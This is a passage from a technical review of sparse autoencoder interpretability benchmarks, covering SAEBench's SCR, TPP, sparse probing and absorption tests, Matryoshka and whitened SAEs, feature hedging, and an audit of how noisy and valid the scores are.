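These terms are changes in accuracy, so a drop is negative and the example gives −0.20 − (−0.01) = −0.19. But in the accompanying text, higher scores are better, which requires counting drops as positive, as the SAEBench software does. For example, in a results file for a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, posted on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and data), removing two latents per class gives an intended drop of 0.079, an unintended drop of 0.019 and a score of 0.060. Removing five gives a score of 0.157.

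The 2024 paper's formula also takes the maximum where SAEBench takes the mean. For the drops in the example, this would give 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, a score based only on the best-targeted class and the worst side effect. Comparing TPP scores between papers therefore requires checking which definition each paper used.

TPP scores also have a lower ceiling than SCR scores. If half of the test texts belong to the class, a probe with no useful information is still right half the time. The three probes in the example start at an average accuracy of 0.96, so a perfect SAE would score about 0.46.

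### Completeness and isolation

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) proposes that both tests should measure completeness and isolation. Completeness means that a small set of latents contains all of a concept, and isolation means that different concepts have different latents. TPP measures the two separately. A large drop in the targeted probe's accuracy indicates completeness, and small drops for the other probes indicate isolation. SCR combines them, because profession accuracy improves most if the ablation removes all of the gender information and none of the profession information.

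The tests use zero ablation because steering, which sets latents to new values, can succeed without completeness. Suppose ten latents each add 1 to a gender probe's output, and the probe classifies the input as female when the total is above 5. Setting one latent to −10 lowers the total from 10 to −1 and changes the classification. Setting it to zero instead leaves a total of 9, which doesn't change the classification.

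Ablation reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the same example, zeroing five of the ten latents lowers the total to 5 and changes the probe's answer, although half the concept remains. A probe's accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold the total falls, so accuracy can drop a lot before the concept is gone.

Adding the reconstruction error back makes the test stricter. It restores any information about gender that the SAE missed, so an SAE can't get a good score just by failing to capture gender.

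SCR and TPP use the language model only to produce the original activations. The experimenter then edits an activation and passes it straight to a linear probe, so once the probes are ready, SCR takes about six minutes per SAE and TPP about two. RAVEL takes about 45 minutes because it has to run the model. A high SCR or TPP score shows that a few latents contain what a probe needs to detect a concept, but the model's later layers may not use those latents.

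### The Matryoshka advantage

On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs have the best SCR and TPP scores in the usual L0 range of about 40 to 200. ReLU SAEs have the lowest scores on both tests. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30–40% on the tests where their advantage is clearest, including SCR.

They lead despite slightly worse reconstruction. At an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE explains 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for a BatchTopK SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* accounts for both results by the nested loss. Leaving out an auxiliary term, this loss is

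$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\| x - b_D - \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i d_i \Big\|_2^2, \qquad m \in \{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\}$$

The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every activation without the rest. If one of them represents female words in general, it has to activate on the name "Lily" too, because a specialised latent further down the list is missing from the smallest reconstruction. This restriction reduces accuracy somewhat, but it favours keeping the general latent intact.

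Without the restriction, a general latent can stop being active on words that have latents of their own, as happened in SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. Removing only the general latent from the larger SAE would leave information about gender wherever these names appeared. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a general latent and the specialised ones.

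*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* isn't independent confirmation of SAEBench's result. Karvonen and Nanda, who helped create SCR and TPP, are authors on both papers, and the Matryoshka paper used SAEBench's own SAEs for comparison. Another test in the Matryoshka paper gives the explanation some support. At an L0 of 40, BatchTopK SAEs used about three latents on average to represent which letter a word starts with, while Matryoshka SAEs used only one. However, training Matryoshka SAEs with five nested sizes took about 50% longer.

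The advantage of Matryoshka training disappears on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents concepts such as professions and demographics less robustly, so the tests have less to measure. This is plausible for Amazon Reviews, which Karvonen and colleagues left out of their 2024 experiments on Pythia-70M because probes could not identify product categories well. It is less convincing for the biographies, because the SHIFT experiment reached 93% for profession on Pythia-70M, which is smaller still. The benefit of Matryoshka training may depend on the model in some way this explanation doesn't cover.

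### Wider dictionaries

For most designs, SCR scores fell as Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary width from about 4,000 to 16,000 and 65,000 latents, even though wider dictionaries have room for more concepts and usually reconstruct activations better. Matryoshka scores generally rose. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, both SCR and TPP scores got worse between 16,000 and a million latents, while reconstruction and the interpretability of individual latents improved.

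Karvonen and colleagues propose feature splitting as the explanation, where a wider SAE divides one general latent into many specific ones. If a small SAE represents gender with 10 latents and a large one with 60, removing 20 latents can delete all the gender latents from the small SAE but at most a third of them from the large one. Under this explanation, the large SAE still contains the information, but an experimenter has to find many more latents to remove it.

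Larger dictionaries may score lower simply because removing 20 latents changes a smaller fraction of them. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison between 16,000 and 65,000 latents for every $N$ from 5 to 500. They report that scores still fell with width for designs without a hierarchy. But in their plot, ReLU SAEs improved with width, although they started from the lowest scores of any design.

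The check is also weaker than it seems, because it removes the same number of latents at both widths. Removing the same fraction would mean comparing 20 latents in the smaller SAE with about 80 in the larger one. If the 80 worked as well as the 20, the concept would be more spread out in the larger SAE but still removable. If they worked worse, the larger SAE would also have mixed the concept with others.

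The larger SAEs may also have been undertrained, because all the SAEBench SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, since the larger SAEs were already better at reconstruction and Matryoshka SAEs improved under the same conditions.

For designs other than Matryoshka, a smaller SAE may therefore work better than the widest one available for removing a concept using only a few latents, even if the smaller one reconstructs activations less accurately.

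### Sparsity and untrained models

SCR and TPP scores peak at different L0 values. Moderate values work well for SCR, and in the 2024 experiments on Gemma-2-2B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored highest between 20 and 100. TPP scores were highest above 400. Karvonen and colleagues explain the TPP result the same way as the RAVEL result, by suggesting that very sparse SAEs pack several concepts into each latent. But this doesn't explain why SCR, which is closer to TPP in design than RAVEL is, has a different optimum.

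In 2024, an untrained ReLU SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP when no language model filtered the latents. About 9,000 of its latents were active at once in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With so many to choose from, the selection may find some that happen to point along a probe's direction, whatever their meaning. A high TPP score at a high L0 is therefore weaker evidence of meaningful latents than the same score at a low L0.

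SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model, but much lower on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP scores across models, because probes on the random model start with much lower accuracy. Lower initial accuracy leaves less to lose, which should reduce the TPP score, but weak probes may also be easier to disrupt, which would raise it.

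### Use in later papers

Researchers have used both scores to argue for new training methods, although *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using either to evaluate SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026), which describes a method for making SAE features better and more stable, reports SCR scores for SAEs with 65,000 latents. On Pythia-160M, the method scored higher than standard training at every sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training scored slightly higher up to an L0 of about 110, and the new method scored higher above that. Much of the new method's advantage on Gemma-2-2B is therefore at L0 values where latents are usually harder to interpret.

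In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) used SCR and TPP to study how a model's activations change over five generations of training on its own text. They relied mainly on probes trained on a few latents and treated the two tests as supporting evidence.

The largest reported gain needs some context. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested the effect of whitening activations before training, and report that it improved TPP by 372%. These are their average scores across Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B:

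| | SCR, standard | SCR, whitened | TPP, standard | TPP, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.098 |
| TopK | 0.311 | 0.304 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The percentage is so large because ReLU SAEs started with scores close to zero. Whitening had no significant effect on either score for TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs with whitening still scored lower than TopK SAEs without it, so switching from ReLU to TopK would improve these scores more than whitening would.

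## Finding a labelled concept in a few latents

It helps to know whether a few latents can detect a concept before trying to edit it. SAEBench tests detection by training a probe on a handful of latents and by tracing the cases missed by a latent that seems to detect the concept well. SAE latents detect many concepts far better than single coordinates of the activation do, but an ordinary probe on the whole activation usually does even better.

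### k-sparse probing

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that can use only $k$ latents. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used such probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to identify neurons that respond to a particular context. SAEBench gives the probe the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, and measures the probe's accuracy on new texts.

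This ranking is cheap but can pick the wrong latent. Here is an invented example where half of the texts contain the concept and neither latent is ever active on the other half:

| Latent | Share of positive texts where active | Activation when active | Difference in averages | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10 | 3 | 65% |
| B | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

With $k = 1$, the test selects A and reports 65%, although B is a perfect detector. With $k = 2$, it selects both. Karvonen and colleagues use this ranking because Gurnee and colleagues found it about as good as more complicated ones.

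Gao and colleagues avoided the problem in their suite of 61 tasks by fitting a separate probe to every latent and keeping the best:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) - (1 - y)\log(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b))\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label and $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before the SAE sets small values to zero. A latent can therefore score well by pointing in a useful direction, even if the SAE rarely activates it. On GPT-2 Small, SAEs with more latents generally scored better, and TopK SAEs generally beat ReLU ones. Both types scored much better than single coordinates of the residual stream. On GPT-4, the scores rose during training, even though the training used no labels.

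SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product categories and sentiment, document language, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The test averages each latent's activation over the first 128 tokens of a text, so it measures whether a concept is present in the text but not at which word.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, all the SAEs clearly beat the baseline of probing single residual-stream coordinates, which scores 0.65. For comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that a public SAE with 65,000 latents at the same layer scores 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five. The large increase from one latent to five suggests that SAEs often spread these concepts over several latents.

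The test is much less useful for choosing between SAEs, because their scores fall in a narrow range. Matryoshka SAEs do best in the usual L0 range, but wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 get the best one-latent scores overall. ReLU SAEs do worst on most of the other tests, so a high probing score doesn't imply that an SAE separates concepts well.

### Comparison with ordinary probes

Single coordinates are an easy baseline to beat. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with the probes a researcher would otherwise use. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a historical figure was a politician or whether a headline made the front page. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data was poor, since a probe that starts from meaningful concepts should have less to learn.

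The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and only the last token of each text. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the top 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were logistic regression on the full activation and four other standard classifiers, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

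Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher choosing from a "quiver" of methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes in the quiver and once without. Choosing by test score would overstate the benefit of SAEs, because with enough attempts some will win by luck. Suppose that logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The researcher would choose the SAE probe, so adding it to the quiver lowers the test score by 0.02.

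Validation data is misleading when its labels are wrong or when the test texts are of a different kind from the validation texts, so in those conditions one SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | Training or test data | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
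| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
| Covariate shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

SAE probes also failed to help on Llama-3.1-8B, where Kantamneni and colleagues repeated all the conditions except covariate shift. They also lost when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, so the selection procedure doesn't explain the result. The choice of layer 20 may have favoured the baselines slightly, since it was their best layer. But the researchers used test scores on the standard datasets to choose which SAEs and values of $k$ to try, which should have favoured the SAEs.

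The best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of at least 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 under a covariate shift, when the researchers translated the test texts into French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. It mostly detected English words for living rooms rather than the concept its description suggests, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". Removing latents with irrelevant descriptions from the probe raised the probe's AUC by only 0.024, so those latents were not the main problem.

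Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes had an advantage when they used every token in a text. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. An earlier report had found an SAE advantage, but it used a single dataset and a baseline with a weak way of combining tokens. Either could explain why its result was different.

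SAE latents compared more favourably on mislabelled data. One latent, active on ungrammatical sentences, exposed many wrong labels in a standard grammar dataset. A majority of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression on the full activation also exposed such errors, so finding them didn't require an SAE. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent matched the corrected labels far more often than logistic regression did. A classifier with only one input has little capacity to fit mistakes in its training labels. Across all sentences, the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

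These experiments set a high standard for SAE latents, because a probe on the full activation can also use information the SAE loses. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only slightly. Performing worse than logistic regression on the full activation therefore doesn't show that the latents are wrong, but it removes one reason to prefer them for detection.

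### From the 113 datasets to sae-probes

The datasets later became a benchmark for comparing SAEs. *SAE Probes Benchmark*, the page for the sae-probes software package, describes how to run the benchmark on any SAE in a common format, with standard, scarce or imbalanced training data. The package can also train ordinary probes on the same tasks, which makes the comparison with a strong baseline easy to repeat.

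SAEBench added sae-probes after its original publication. Unlike the 35-task version, sae-probes uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, and it covers far more datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics it audited. Scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable. The public SAE that scored 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five on the original tasks scores 0.76 and 0.80 on sae-probes.

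Better SAE designs have brought little improvement on these tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same researchers, concludes that better reconstruction has not led to better probing in difficult conditions. Sparsity made a clearer difference, with less sparse SAEs (those with a higher L0) making better probes, while the number of latents hardly mattered.

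### The first-letter test

A probing score shows how many cases were missed, but not why. To find out why, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the first letter of a word, a concept whose value is certain for every token. They gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the latent whose encoder direction best matched it.

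The tests covered public SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on every layer of Gemma-2-2B. No SAE's first-letter latents matched the probes' F1 scores. These latents had high precision but low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0.

In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words with S but silent on "short", even though the probe recognised the S and the model could name it. A different latent, 1085, was active on variants of the word "short". Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but it was about five times as active. The two therefore wrote a similar amount of the S direction into the residual stream. With invented activations of 10 and 50, the contributions are:

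| Word | From "starts with S" latent | From "short" latent | Total along the S direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| "short" | 0 | 50 × 0.12 = 6 | 6 |

Two ablations confirmed that the model used this information. Zeroing latent 1085 on the word "short" lowered the score of the letter S, relative to other letters, far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from latent 1085 and ablated only what remained, so the latent helped the model spell the word through its S direction rather than its meaning of "short".

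This is feature absorption, as with the "pig" and "mammal" latents. It lowers the ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty as well as L0. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, separate latents have a total strength of 2 on the word "short", while one latent pointing halfway between them has a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four planted features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature was inactive exactly when both were present. A hierarchy is therefore enough to cause absorption, even if every feature is a direction and the SAE has room for all of them.

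Feature splitting is easier to deal with than absorption, which hides each exception in a latent that appears to be about something else. In another SAE, one latent was active on words starting with a lower-case "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". A probe with two latents does noticeably better than a probe with one, so someone looking for "starts with L" can find both.

### Measuring absorption

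The original metric counts a word as absorbed if the linear probe classifies it correctly, all the main latents for the letter are inactive, and ablation identifies one dominant latent whose direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's. Chanin and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.025. About one in nine random directions would pass that threshold in 2,304 dimensions, so the metric depends mostly on the ablation. The "short" latent's similarity of 0.12 is far above chance. By this measure, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

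This metric probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count words where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents share the missing part. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved the spelling information to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the word itself has little effect.

Karvonen and colleagues changed the metric to deal with both problems. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, and let latent $i$ have activation $a_i$ and direction $d_i$. For words that the probe classifies correctly and the main latents don't fully account for, the SAEBench score is the share of the letter's representation that comes from other latents:

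$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Other correctly classified words score 0, and the final score is the average. If the main latent contributes 2 on the word "short", the "short" latent contributes 5, and ten other latents contribute 0.1 each, absorption is 6/8, or 0.75.

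The definition allows thresholds on which latents count as absorbing, but SAEBench's settings effectively turn them off. Any latent with even a tiny positive component along the probe's direction counts, so the ten small latents in the example all count. This should inflate the score most when many latents are active. Karvonen and colleagues still found less absorption at high L0, so the benefit of a higher L0 is probably real.

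The results by design and width on Gemma-2-2B are among the clearest in SAEBench:

- Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption and ReLU SAEs the most.
- P-anneal SAEs consistently have less absorption than gated SAEs, although gated SAEs preserve the model's predictions better.
- Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents makes absorption worse for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.
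- Absorption also increases with width in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

A wider dictionary can give a word such as "short" its own latent, and each such latent adds another chance for absorption. Choosing the widest SAE to get more specific concepts may therefore make the latents for general concepts less reliable.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE is too narrow to have a latent for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latents of related features.

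Suppose a general feature $f_1$ occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with a more specific feature $f_2$ in another 10%. The features are perpendicular and have length 1, and the SAE has one latent, with the same direction in its encoder and decoder. If the latent points exactly along $f_1$, the only error is the missing $f_2$, which adds 1 to the squared error in 10% of activations, for an average of 0.10. Tilting the latent to about $0.96 f_1 + 0.29 f_2$ lowers the average to about 0.07. The tilt makes the reconstruction slightly worse when $f_1$ is alone, but improves it by more when $f_2$ is present. The loss is therefore lower for a latent that represents neither feature cleanly.

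A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before. If two features tend to avoid each other, the SAE mixes in a negative amount of the missing one. The two problems compare as follows:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use fewer latents | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
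| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the latent | Misses some cases | Contains part of another feature |
| Worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also trained the original SAE for the same extra time, so that changes from ordinary training wouldn't count. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, the old latents should lose those parts. The hedging score is how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones, minus how far they move along 64 random directions.

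On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but remained above zero at 65,536 latents. In one case, a single added latent was active on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the added latent's direction was active on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

Matryoshka SAEs score well on absorption, but they are also prone to hedging because their smallest subset of latents behaves like a very narrow SAE. The absorption score doesn't measure whether these latents contain parts of other features. Chanin and colleagues tried reducing the weight of the smaller subsets in the loss, so that each counted about 75% as much as the next larger one. This improved k-sparse probing and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs, while absorption remained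 low. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) scores were better with higher weights. The best balance probably differs between features, so one set of weights can't remove both absorption and hedging.

### What a good single-latent score proves

A good score shows that a latent's activation correlates with the label in the dataset, but the reason may have nothing to do with the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent with an AUC of about 0.99 on three different news topics. They concluded that it was responding to differences in text length between the positive and negative examples. Another latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, mainly because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. Testing the latent on texts from another source is a simple way to catch such cases.

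High probe scores may also come partly from the input text. Karvonen and colleagues found that full probes reached 94% on Pythia-1B and 84% on a version with random weights, so the words alone provide much of the information for these tasks. SAEs trained on the random version did much worse at sparse probing than SAEs trained on the real one, which suggests that SAEs trained on the real model do capture something it learned. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a result by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing. Using labels to select the best of thousands of latents can make up for a poor dictionary.

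A latent that detects a concept may still play no part in the model's answer. Guo and colleagues found that a linear probe poorly predicts the effect of ablating a latent. The evidence for "short" is stronger because the researchers ablated the latent and then checked which part of it mattered. SAEBench's version of the absorption score leaves out the ablation so that it can cover every layer. It therefore shows where the SAE puts the information about a letter, but not whether the model uses it there.

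## How noisy and how valid the benchmark scores are

Researchers often prefer one SAE design to another because of a difference of a few hundredths on SAEBench. David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) examines whether the scores can support such choices. It covers RAVEL, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), two versions of sparse probing, and automated interpretability, in which one language model describes latents and another uses the descriptions to predict when they are active. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. On balance, the evidence supports this for TPP, and for SCR when the test removes many latents, but it is more mixed for SCR when the test removes about ten.

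Chanin also co-authored SAEBench and worked on its absorption test. The audit leaves it out because the test diagnoses one fault and doesn't measure overall quality.

### Repeating one evaluation

To measure the noise in the tests themselves, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE was a public Gemma Scope model with about 65,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their mean.

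| Score | Coefficient of variation | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL Cause | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.2% | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
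| SCR, 10 latents removed | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 2.8% | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The coefficient of variation exaggerates the differences in noise between tests. SCR with 500 latents and TPP with 50 have almost the same standard deviation, but TPP's coefficient is nearly four times as large because its mean is close to zero. Probing's high mean lowers its coefficient, because even a useless SAE gets more than half of the answers right.

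RAVEL's Disentangle score is much steadier than its Cause score, although it is the average of Cause and Isolation. If those two varied independently, with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The actual figure is 0.001, so Isolation must fall by almost exactly as much as Cause rises. A likely reason is that the trained mask swaps more latents in some runs than in others. A single run therefore gives a precise overall score but only a rough idea of the balance between changing and preserving facts. (An appendix to the audit swaps the descriptions of Isolation and Disentangle, but its numbers fit the usual definitions.)

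The noise also depends on the SAE. For TPP with 50 latents, the coefficient of variation was 7% on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and 6% on one for Llama-3.1-8B, so the 23% is unusually high. For SCR with 500 latents, the coefficient ranged from 3% on Llama to 27% on GPT-2 Small.

### How large a difference has to be

The last column of the table gives the smallest difference that would be convincing if a researcher ran each of two SAEs once. If one run has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Chanin estimates $\sigma$ by $s$, the standard deviation of only five runs, and allows for the uncertainty in this estimate by using a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

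$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 2.78 \cdot 1.41\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this in about 5% of comparisons.

The audit includes the same five runs for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents at the same layer, which allows a realistic comparison. Suppose a researcher ran each SAE once and happened to get its average scores:

| Score | 65,000 latents | 16,000 latents | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
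|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.083 |

The researcher could conclude that the larger SAE scores higher on RAVEL and that the smaller one scores higher on SCR with 10 latents removed. The smaller SAE's TPP score is almost 50% higher than the larger one's, but that difference could easily be noise.

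Repeating the evaluation helps. With $S$ runs of each SAE, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s \sqrt{2/S}$$

This is about $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five. (The audit prints $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which don't follow from its formula.) With five runs each, the TPP threshold falls to about 0.03, so the difference of 0.044 becomes convincing.

These thresholds apply to comparisons between two particular SAEs. A claim that one training method is better than another also has to allow for variation between training runs, which can be much larger. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, five SAEs that differed only in training seed had a standard deviation of 0.009 on RAVEL Disentangle, about nine times the 0.001 from repeating the evaluation. With one SAE per method, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.035.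 The 0.010 difference between the two Gemma Scope SAEs is therefore probably real for those SAEs, but it is weak evidence about which width is better in general.

### Scores during training

Chanin also tracked the scores during training, reasoning that a good measure should rise as an SAE improves. The experiment used two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each with 32,768 latents and trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The scores for both kinds of probing, for RAVEL Disentangle and for automated interpretability all rose throughout training.

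TPP rose when the test removed up to 10 latents but fell for all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. SCR with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin fitted these slopes over 1.4 billion tokens, so the steeper one amounts to a loss of about 0.09, roughly three times the smallest reliable difference.

Chanin regards a falling score as a clear sign of a bad metric, but the fall in SCR could be informative. Longer training may make concepts harder to remove with a few latents, because the pressure for sparsity encourages feature absorption and splitting. One of the Matryoshka SAEs, which show less absorption, improved very slightly on the same test. Measuring absorption at the same checkpoints would help decide between the two explanations. Splitting is a less convincing explanation for the falls when 500 latents are removed, since that many should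 cover even a widely split concept.

The audit's conclusion that these scores make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one is too strong. The slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, so they compare partly trained SAEs with fully trained ones.

In another experiment, Chanin tested whether the scores can distinguish similar SAEs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three random seeds per variant. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. For each of 34 scores, he divided the variance into differences between variants, between seeds, and between checkpoints of the same training run. In simulations of pure noise, differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance in fewer than one in 1,000 trials.

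The variants accounted for more than 20% in only seven of the 34 scores. Three of these measure reconstruction in closely related ways, and a fourth is the fraction of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL Disentangle. The variants accounted for 9% in SCR with 10 latents removed and 5% in TPP with 50.

The result for RAVEL is weaker than the simulation suggests. The simulation drew fresh noise for every checkpoint, but a seed can affect every checkpoint in a training run. Each variant's average covers three seeds, so seed noise alone should make the variance between variants about a third as large as the variance between seeds. For RAVEL Disentangle, seeds accounted for 26% of the variance, so we would expect about 9% between variants from noise alone, but the actual figure was 25%. Under a standard F-test, a gap this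 large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The evidence for sae-probes with one latent is much stronger, because variants accounted for 27% of the variance and seeds for only 8%.

Nobody knows whether the four variants differ in quality, so a score that fails to separate them isn't necessarily bad. But if a researcher trained each variant once and reported the winner, that result would be mostly due to chance. Which variant came out best also depended on the score used. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four SAEs in the first experiment, which differed in design or L0, and only 0.08 for the similar variants.

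### Checking scores against planted features

A score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the artificial data in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant 16,384 known features. The generator builds each activation in three steps:

1. It chooses which features are active. The base rates run from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, with weak correlations between features.
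2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's four children can be active at once.
3. It gives each active feature $i$ a strength $c_i$ and adds up the features' directions $d_i$ and a fixed bias $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

About 34 features are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that with 768-dimensional activations, the features interfere with each other about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B.

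Two measures compare an SAE with the planted features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is about directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, in the way that makes the total similarity as high as possible, and averages the absolute cosine similarity over the $n$ pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

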